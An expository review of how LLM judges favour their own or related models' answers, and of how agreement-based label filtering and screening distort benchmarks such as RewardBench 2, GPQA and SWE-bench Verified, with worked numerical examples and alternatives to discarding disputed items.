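Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Verification Mirage* whether models accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. Six open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In a second experiment, each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how plausible each model's mistakes were to all the judges, the odds of acceptance were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own mistakes. At these ratios,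 a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

These adjustments leave another explanation open. A model may miss more of its own mistakes than other models' mistakes because it can answer some of the questions that the others got wrong. A model that overlooks a fracture will accept "no fracture" from anyone. The cause doesn't matter for filtering, because the wrong label passes either way.

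Having the model solve the question again without seeing its first answer exposed few mistakes. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A narrower check worked better. The model compared its answer with an alternative, identified a visible detail that would distinguish them, and then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The reported counts imply that the share of accepted answers that were correct rose only from about 43% to 46%.

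Medical images are especially hard. The five models that Jin and colleagues compared accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image benchmarks than on medical images.

### Checking proofs step by step

Weak verifiers are also lenient with written mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or built on an earlier error. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

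Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of each verifier's accuracy on correct and wrong steps. The rates below follow from those averages:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy of accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 60% |

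Llama accepted the largest share of correct steps, but using it as a filter would have raised accuracy by only two points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably catch more errors.

Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude each checked solutions written by all three models. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate on its own work may not reflect self-preference. All three caught the largest share in Claude's solutions. In this experiment, how hard an error was to spot seems to have mattered more than which model made it.

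Pandit and colleagues find that, on most problems, each model's verdicts on its own steps were correct more often than the steps themselves. This is somewhat encouraging, but a model needs little skill at judging to achieve it. If 58% of a solution's steps are correct, a model that accepts every step gives the right verdict on 58%. It exceeds that figure if it rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

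Running gpt-oss-20B up to 16 times with little reasoning and taking a majority vote was hardly better than running it once. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100.

### Better answers and hard questions

A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, allow for this with the DBG score, named after the difference between a biased judge and a gold judge:

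DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate from gold judgements.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against those of Llama 3.1 70B. It preferred its own answers in 52.3% of cases, but their gold win rate was 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, so comparing the two judges without the gold labels would suggest self-preference by Qwen.

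Small judges had much higher scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a high score doesn't have to mean self-preference. A judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if they deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40.

The score also depends on the gold judgements, which came from a vote of three other language models. The vote matched human preferences on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. For an experiment on writing style, the researchers left out one of the three gold judges. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 70B then rose from 0.4 to 3.3, while that of the 8B version fell from 21.6 to 18.7. Changing the gold panel can thus make one model appear more biased and another less.

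Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a baseline that also allows for poor judgement on hard questions. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than another model's, and measure the probability that the judge picks its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from a third model and repeat the comparison. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

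self-preference = *P*(picks own inferior answer) − *P*(picks third model's inferior answer).

Some of their results show how much the baseline matters. The third column follows from the other two figures:

| Judge and test | Picks own inferior answer | Picks third model's inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
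| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

In a reproduction of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in all, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way exceeded the baseline. Half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

Results varied widely around this average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 judges still showed significant self-preference, and the excess grew from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. By contrast, DBG scores fell as models got larger. The two studies used different tests, but the results probably differ partly because a DBG score includes the effect of small models' poor judgement, which this baseline removes.

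The baseline shows whether a judge treats its own mistakes differently from other models' mistakes. A filter can still fail when there is no difference, because a judge that accepts other models' mistakes will also accept its own.

Another way to control for quality is to compare answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers whose scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each model judged its own answer against another model's in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other models' and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

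Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline, based on pairs of other models' answers, that is meant to remove general preferences for a style. But they define the baseline as half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, so it corrects for inconsistency and not for style. A judge that favours detailed answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

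### Blind judging and authorship labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and repeated the task 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

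The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly.

After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. A judge that varies its scores so little can appear to favour itself without doing so. If it gives every selection a 6 and its own deserve a 4, it overrates them, but it overrates every other weak selection as well. A second analysis, which kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between them, also found no significant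 effect on average.

In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while the true source made no significant difference. Six judges raised their scores when told a selection was their own and lowered them when told it was another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

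The effect also appeared with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. A "self" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

A judge has much less to recognise in a list of story ingredients than in a page of its own prose, so the blind result may not extend to ordinary text. The effect of the labels is more likely to generalise. It is also easier to avoid, and the inspection prompts in Themis already do so by leaving the author unnamed.

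### Preference for the same family

A judge may also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from those families. No judge assessed its own answers. The judges gave 9,312 verdicts, covering every pair of families in both orders.

The simplest test would ask whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to the other families' answers. By that measure Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had almost none, but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers:

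| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate from same-family judge | Win rate from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Each of the four families got more support from its own judge. For the 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed, adding their label to the statistical model didn't reduce this effect. The human labels were uncertain, since the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

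Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. On average, judges assigned each word fragment in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiar wording causes the effect, because clearer writing could be both easier to predict and better.

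The judges in this study were not very reliable. They reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers changed places, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which makes any preference look smaller. Even so, panels in which one judge belonged to the same model family as one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Circular validation and RewardBench 2

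Circular validation can favour a model even without self-preference. Suppose one judge labels yes-or-no items with 90% accuracy, a second judge labels them with 80% accuracy, and their errors are independent. The makers of a test keep only the items on which the two judges agree. If the second judge later takes the test and repeats its verdicts, it scores 100%. An unrelated judge that is also 80% accurate on the original items scores 78%. A related judge that copies the second judge half the time, and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy, scores 89%, although it is no more accurate on the original items than the other two.

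*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test for reward models and other judges that partly has this structure. Most of its 1,865 items ask a judge to pick the one good answer out of four. The labels come from different sources in each of its six areas:

| Area | Items | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o, then Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human spot checks |
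| Precise instructions | 160 | Computer code, with a human check of every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote of model answers, with a human check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written criteria, with a human check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Prompts designed to produce off-topic answers, with a human check of the method |
| Ties | 102 | Questions and answers that the researchers wrote with help from AI |

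Only the factuality labels rest mainly on agreement between models. They cover a quarter of the items and make up a sixth of the overall score. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed.

The benchmark also scores Claude Sonnet 3.7 itself. Claude had picked the labelled answer on every item that was kept, so it could have scored 100% on factuality by repeating its choices. It scored 73.3%, well below the 87.2% of the best judge listed, which is based on a Qwen model. This may be because the task changed. Claude had to pick the most accurate answer in the check, but in the test it had to either pick the best answer or rate each one separately. Claude may still have benefited from its role, but we can't tell how much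 from these scores.

GPT-4o's influence may be easier to see in the reward models that the researchers trained from five starting models, using either 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o or 80,000 from another collection. All five scored higher on factuality with GPT-4o's preferences than with the other collection, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Factuality was the only area where all five did better with GPT-4o's preferences, and all five scored lower with them on average across the six areas. Circular validation would produce this pattern, because GPT-4o also set the first factuality labels. But the pattern could also arise if GPT-4o's preferences contained more useful examples of factual errors.

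*VerifyBench* (2025) used disagreement between models in the opposite way. For its harder part, five models judged whether answers were correct, and the researchers picked 2,000 cases in which the models split three to two. Human annotators then set the labels. This puts the five models at a disadvantage, because two or three of them were wrong on every item. Their average accuracy on these items must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are in general. The selection also leaves out any answer that all five misjudged.

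### Other families, hidden authorship and human checks

Using a checker from another family should reduce self-preference and family preference, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains from it. But models from different companies share many errors, and a weak checker from another family may be worse than self-verification. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90% of the wrong steps in the olympiad solutions, even though none of the solutions came from its own family. It is therefore better to choose a checker by the share of wrong labels it accepts than by its maker. A benchmark should also leave the checker's family out of the ranking, or at least mark that family's scores.

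Hiding authorship takes almost no effort and removes the effect of labels such as "your own selection". It doesn't remove mistakes that a model makes both when answering and when judging. The models in the medical study weren't told who had written the answers, and they still accepted their own mistakes more readily. A judge may also respond to familiar wording even when no name is shown.

Rewriting the answers can better hide which model wrote them. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both models' answers in the same style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. But rewriting can also add or remove mistakes, so it is better suited to measuring bias than to checking correctness.

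People can estimate how well the filter works, whatever causes its errors, by checking a random sample of the labels it keeps. In the example at the start of this section, they would expect to find about 15 errors in a sample of 200 if the checker accepted 30% of the wrong labels, and about 35 if it accepted 80%. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. The people checking should not see the checker's verdicts, which could anchor their judgments.

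The work can be slow when the material is difficult. The mathematicians who graded the olympiad solutions averaged at least 16 minutes per step, and at that rate 200 labels would take about 54 hours. If the sample contains too many errors, the project needs a better checker or more human labels. People should also check some rejected labels, because a sample of kept labels can't show how many correct ones the checker threw away.

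## What an agreement filter discards and how it changes a test

Annotators disagree more often about hard items than about easy ones, so an agreement filter makes a dataset easier as well as cleaner. It also removes items on which people hold different but reasonable opinions. When the remaining items are used as a test, both changes affect the scores.

### How filtering can raise a score

Suppose Ann and Ben both label the same 1,000 yes-or-no items, half of them easy and half hard. Each annotator is right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half.

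| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 451 | 180 | 631 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| Disagree (discarded) | 48 | 240 | 288 |

Hard items fall from 50% of the set to 36%, and 31% of the surviving hard labels are still wrong.

Suppose two models take the test, and their errors are independent of Ann's and Ben's. Model A is right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and Model B is right on 90% of the easy items and 75% of the hard ones.

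| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on all 1,000 items | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| True accuracy on the surviving items | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Score against the surviving labels | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Model A's true accuracy rises by almost five points only because the test has become easier. Model B gains less because its advantage is on hard items, which the filter tends to remove. When the surviving labels serve as gold labels, Model A scores higher than Model B, even though it is the weaker model. Nearly all the wrong labels are on hard items, where they lower Model B's score more because it is right more often. Ann's unfiltered labels would also have put Model A first, by 71.3% to 70.5%, so the ranking was already wrong before filtering, and the filter didn't correct it.

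### Wrong labels and contested labels

A label is wrong if it conflicts with the facts or with what the annotator would say on reflection. It is contested if careful people who understand the item still choose different labels. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why an item may have no single correct label. The item may be ambiguous, with too little context to show what a speaker meant, or the criterion may rest on a vague concept, such as "stereotype".

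An agreement filter can't distinguish contested items from hard ones. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment toxic, 40% don't, and nobody has made a slip. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, as often as Ann and Ben agree on a hard item. When they do agree, both hold the minority view 31% of the time. In those cases, the comment enters the test with a label that most people reject and no sign that anyone disputed it.

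Some items stay contested however many people label them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites earlier research finding that people's disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another are systematic rather than just noise. Each of the paper's items had 100 human labels, which were unanimous for some items and split almost evenly three ways for others.

### What experts disagree about

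The experts who compared research reports for Hwang and colleagues often disagreed because they valued different things. One expert's overall rankings most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to relevance and to whether citations supported the claims. Neither was making a mistake, since the instructions told them to use their own preferences.

The experts also disagreed more when the systems were close in quality. They agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between a strong system and a weak one, but on 55.3% of comparisons between the two strongest. The automatic scores matched the experts' preferences on 83.7% of the first group and 43.4% of the second. Easier comparisons therefore probably explain part of the improvement the researchers saw when they kept only the items the experts agreed on. That filter also raised the correlation between the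 automatic and human rankings of the six systems from 0.40 to 0.60. With so few systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the correlation by about 0.13, so the rise may reflect only a small change in the order.

In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Experts who had written the questions themselves more often called the difference subjective, while those working on other people's questions near their field more often switched. Whether a disagreement is treated as an error or a matter of opinion can therefore depend on the expert reviewing it. Some of the switching may be due to anchoring, because the experts saw the judge's reasons when these were available.

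### Errors that only one annotator notices

Sometimes the annotator who disagrees is right. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked factual errors. The annotators agreed 77% of the time on the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators, but they unanimously found an error in only six.

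GPT-5 then checked the answers as a judge. Medical experts and fact checkers separately reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the annotators disagreed with each other or an annotator disagreed with GPT-5. The medical experts found errors in 84% of the 834 sections, and the fact checkers found errors in 75%.

By the medical experts' verdicts, an individual annotator caught only 21% of the errors, but 87% of the errors annotators marked were real. Since annotators almost never marked an error unanimously, an agreement filter would have discarded nearly all of these correct findings and left a test with six errors in 1,339 sections.

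Such a test would also have made GPT-5 look useless, because only 2% of the errors it reported counted as real under the agreed labels alone. After the reviews, 90% did, whichever group's verdicts the researchers used.

These results probably understate the annotators' skill. The reviewers sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations as errors, although the annotators had no instructions to flag them. The reviewers also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which could have persuaded them that a correct statement was wrong. Among the reviewers, pairs of medical experts gave different verdicts on the same section 19% of the time, and pairs of fact checkers did so 33% of the time.

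Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, another set of medical answers. Medical experts reviewed some of the sections that the dataset treated as correct but GPT-5 disputed, and they found errors in 78% of the sections they reviewed. Some of these errors may have been outside the dataset's scope, such as one about how to classify cheese in dietary advice for pregnancy.

### Validating a judge when several ratings are defensible

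Most annotation tasks make people choose one label even when they think that two would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking for a response set instead, which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable. They describe how response sets turn into ordinary labels with the equation

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

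Here *θ* gives the share of people who would hold each response set after careful thought, *E* describes how slips alter those sets, and *F* describes how people pick one label from a set. *O* is the resulting distribution of single labels.

Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called not toxic, and 40% would accept either. If a quarter of those who accept either label choose "toxic" when they have to pick one, 40% of the labels will be "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". A judge that answers "toxic" will disagree with the majority label, even though 70% of people would accept its answer.

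The same split would appear if 40% of people accepted only "toxic" and 60% accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels can't distinguish such cases, even if nobody makes a slip, unless there is an option for every set of answers a person might accept. Adding the option "either" would be enough here.

In simulations, the choice of judge usually depended less on annotators' mistakes than on how people and judges picked one label from several reasonable ones, even when people reported the wrong response set 30% of the time. An agreement filter can remove some of these mistakes, but it can't recover reasonable answers that annotators had no way to record.

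The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Validation with single labels sometimes selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

Response sets are not a safe choice if researchers have to guess them, however. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on a dataset of online comments that recorded only one choice per person. They therefore had to assume how many people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The table shows how often the selected judge made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment:

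| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge selected by agreement with the majority label | Judge selected by comparing response sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Mistral Small, 6% |
| 20% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Mistral Small, 52% |
| 40% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |

Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority led to the better judge when few people would have accepted both labels, and to the worse one when many would have. A project can find out which case applies by collecting response sets for a sample of its items.

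### BenchPreS and GPQA

Removing contested items makes sense when a test is meant to cover only clear cases. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots ignore a user's stored preferences when appropriate. For example, a user may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter to a tax official.

Three of the researchers independently labelled whether each preference suited each situation, and they kept only unanimous labels. This removed just 5.7% of the candidates, mostly borderline cases such as unusual formatting that one person might find helpful and another unprofessional. The choice of situations probably mattered more. The team had started with 49 and kept 39, excluding those where the right answer might depend on culture or personal relationships, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner.

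The remaining mistakes are easy to interpret. GPT-5.2 applied a preference in 41% of the cases where it should have held back, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 86%. These scores are little evidence of how the models handle harder judgments, such as what is appropriate in a message to a former partner. The scores also depend on DeepSeek-R1, which judged whether a preference appeared in each response. It disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of 300 responses, so scoring errors may matter more than the borderline labels the team removed.

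GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions published by Rein, Hou and colleagues in 2023. A question generally entered its Diamond subset only if two experts reached the recorded answer and at least two of three skilled non-experts, who could search the web, got it wrong. The second requirement limits the number of easy questions in the subset. But the first can still remove a correctly labeled question that is too hard for the experts who test it.

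Selecting questions this way also distorts the human scores. Suppose three people guess at random on questions with four options. Each is right 25% of the time, but on the questions that at most one of them gets right, their average is 17%. A new group of guessers would still score 25% on those questions. The experts' scores are biased upward, because the researchers chose questions that those experts had answered correctly. A fair comparison between models and people therefore needs people whose answers weren't used to select the questions.

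### What the screening of SWE-bench Verified missed

SWE-bench measures programming ability using real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see, including tests written for the original fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers checked each task for unclear descriptions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three reported a serious flaw, which is a stricter rule than a majority vote. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

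The screening also made the test easier. Tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour made up about 22% of the original tasks but only 9% of the final 500, although OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could. By these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the screening favours clearly written problems with well-defined solutions, which are not typical of an engineer's daily work.

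GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of those that passed screening. The shift towards easier tasks explains only part of this rise, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if screening had removed impossible tasks. Screening also removed some feasible tasks, since the two scores imply that GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of those discarded.

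Many flawed tasks remained. In June 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

A larger audit found more. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. If an engineer reported a problem, another team checked it. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

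- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a fix for three separate problems.
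- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. The 59.4% rate may not hold for the whole benchmark because the 138 tasks were not a random sample.

The developers who did the original screening knew to look for such flaws. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes an example of a test that requires the exact wording of a warning that the description doesn't mention. OpenAI doesn't explain why three developers could all miss the same flaw. One plausible reason is that, to notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that differs from the original one. Another is that the developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, although they had time to study them. By 2026, reviewers could use o3's repeated failures to find the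 tasks most likely to have a hidden requirement.

Three reviewers can also miss many flaws even if their errors are independent. Suppose two-thirds of the original tasks were flawed, each reviewer independently missed 45% of the flawed tasks, and nobody rejected a sound one. All three would then pass 9% of the flawed tasks. Because so many of the original tasks were flawed, about 15% of the tasks that passed would still be flawed, which is close to the minimum that the audit found.

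Screening the tasks also couldn't prevent models from learning the answers. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later version of the software. Because of both problems, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

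SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, which reduced the risk of anchoring.

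The engineers also found more tests that were so lenient they could accept an incomplete solution. They considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit that starts with tasks that models fail, as the February audit did, is likely to miss this flaw.

### Alternatives to discarding disputed items

Instead of discarding disputed items, researchers can keep the full distribution of labels, ask experts to decide, report scores on disputed items separately, or check a random sample of the agreed items. For Ann and Ben's 1,000 items, the costs might look like this:

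| Method | Extra work | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the distribution, with 25 labels per item | 23,000 labels | Slips remain mixed with real differences of opinion |
| Send disputed items to experts | 288 expert verdicts | 81 wrong labels on which Ann and Ben agreed |
| Report agreed and disputed items separately | 288 labels to break the ties | About a third of the disputed labels are wrong |
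| Audit a random sample of agreed items | 100 expert verdicts | Most wrong labels stay in the data |

**Keeping the distribution** means recording the share of people who chose each label, such as the 60% who called a comment toxic, and testing how closely a judge's probabilities match it. This preserves contested labels, but estimating the shares accurately takes many annotators. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five people has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 25 people has a standard error of 10. Still, even a few extra labels can help with choosing a judge. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did.

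**Sending disputed items to experts** keeps the hard items in the test. If the experts are always right, 8% of the labels in the example are wrong, compared with 11% after filtering, and hard items still make up half the set. But experts are expensive. Those in the study by Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports and earned $31 an hour on average, so each comparison cost about $25. Experts may also be unable to settle a question quickly, or at all. In 12% of their initial judgements for Cecil and Freedman, the medical experts said they needed to do more research. For contested items, an expert's verdict may only replace one reasonable opinion with another.

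**Reporting separate scores** takes little extra work if the labels already exist, and it shows whether a model does well only on the clear cases. Hwang and colleagues gave one set of results for all comparisons and another for those on which the experts agreed. When Ann and Ben disagree, a third annotator with the same accuracy would break the tie correctly only 66% of the time, so a low score on the disputed items could result from wrong labels, a weak model, or both. Scores on small groups of items are also imprecise. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 tasks that take more than an hour, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

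**Auditing agreed items** is the only one of these methods that directly measures how many wrong labels pass the filter. In the example, a random sample of 100 agreed items would contain about 11 wrong labels, and the researchers could then estimate that 6% to 19% of all agreed labels are wrong. Even if the auditors found no errors in 100 items, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

The sample has to be random. Cecil and Freedman mainly reviewed sections that someone had disputed, and OpenAI's audits focused on tasks that looked suspicious. These reviews were good at finding errors, but they couldn't show how many remained among items nobody had questioned. The auditors also need enough expertise to notice mistakes that the original annotators shared. In the example, having experts review every disputed item and audit 100 agreed ones would take 388 expert verdicts, compared with 1,000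 to label the whole set.
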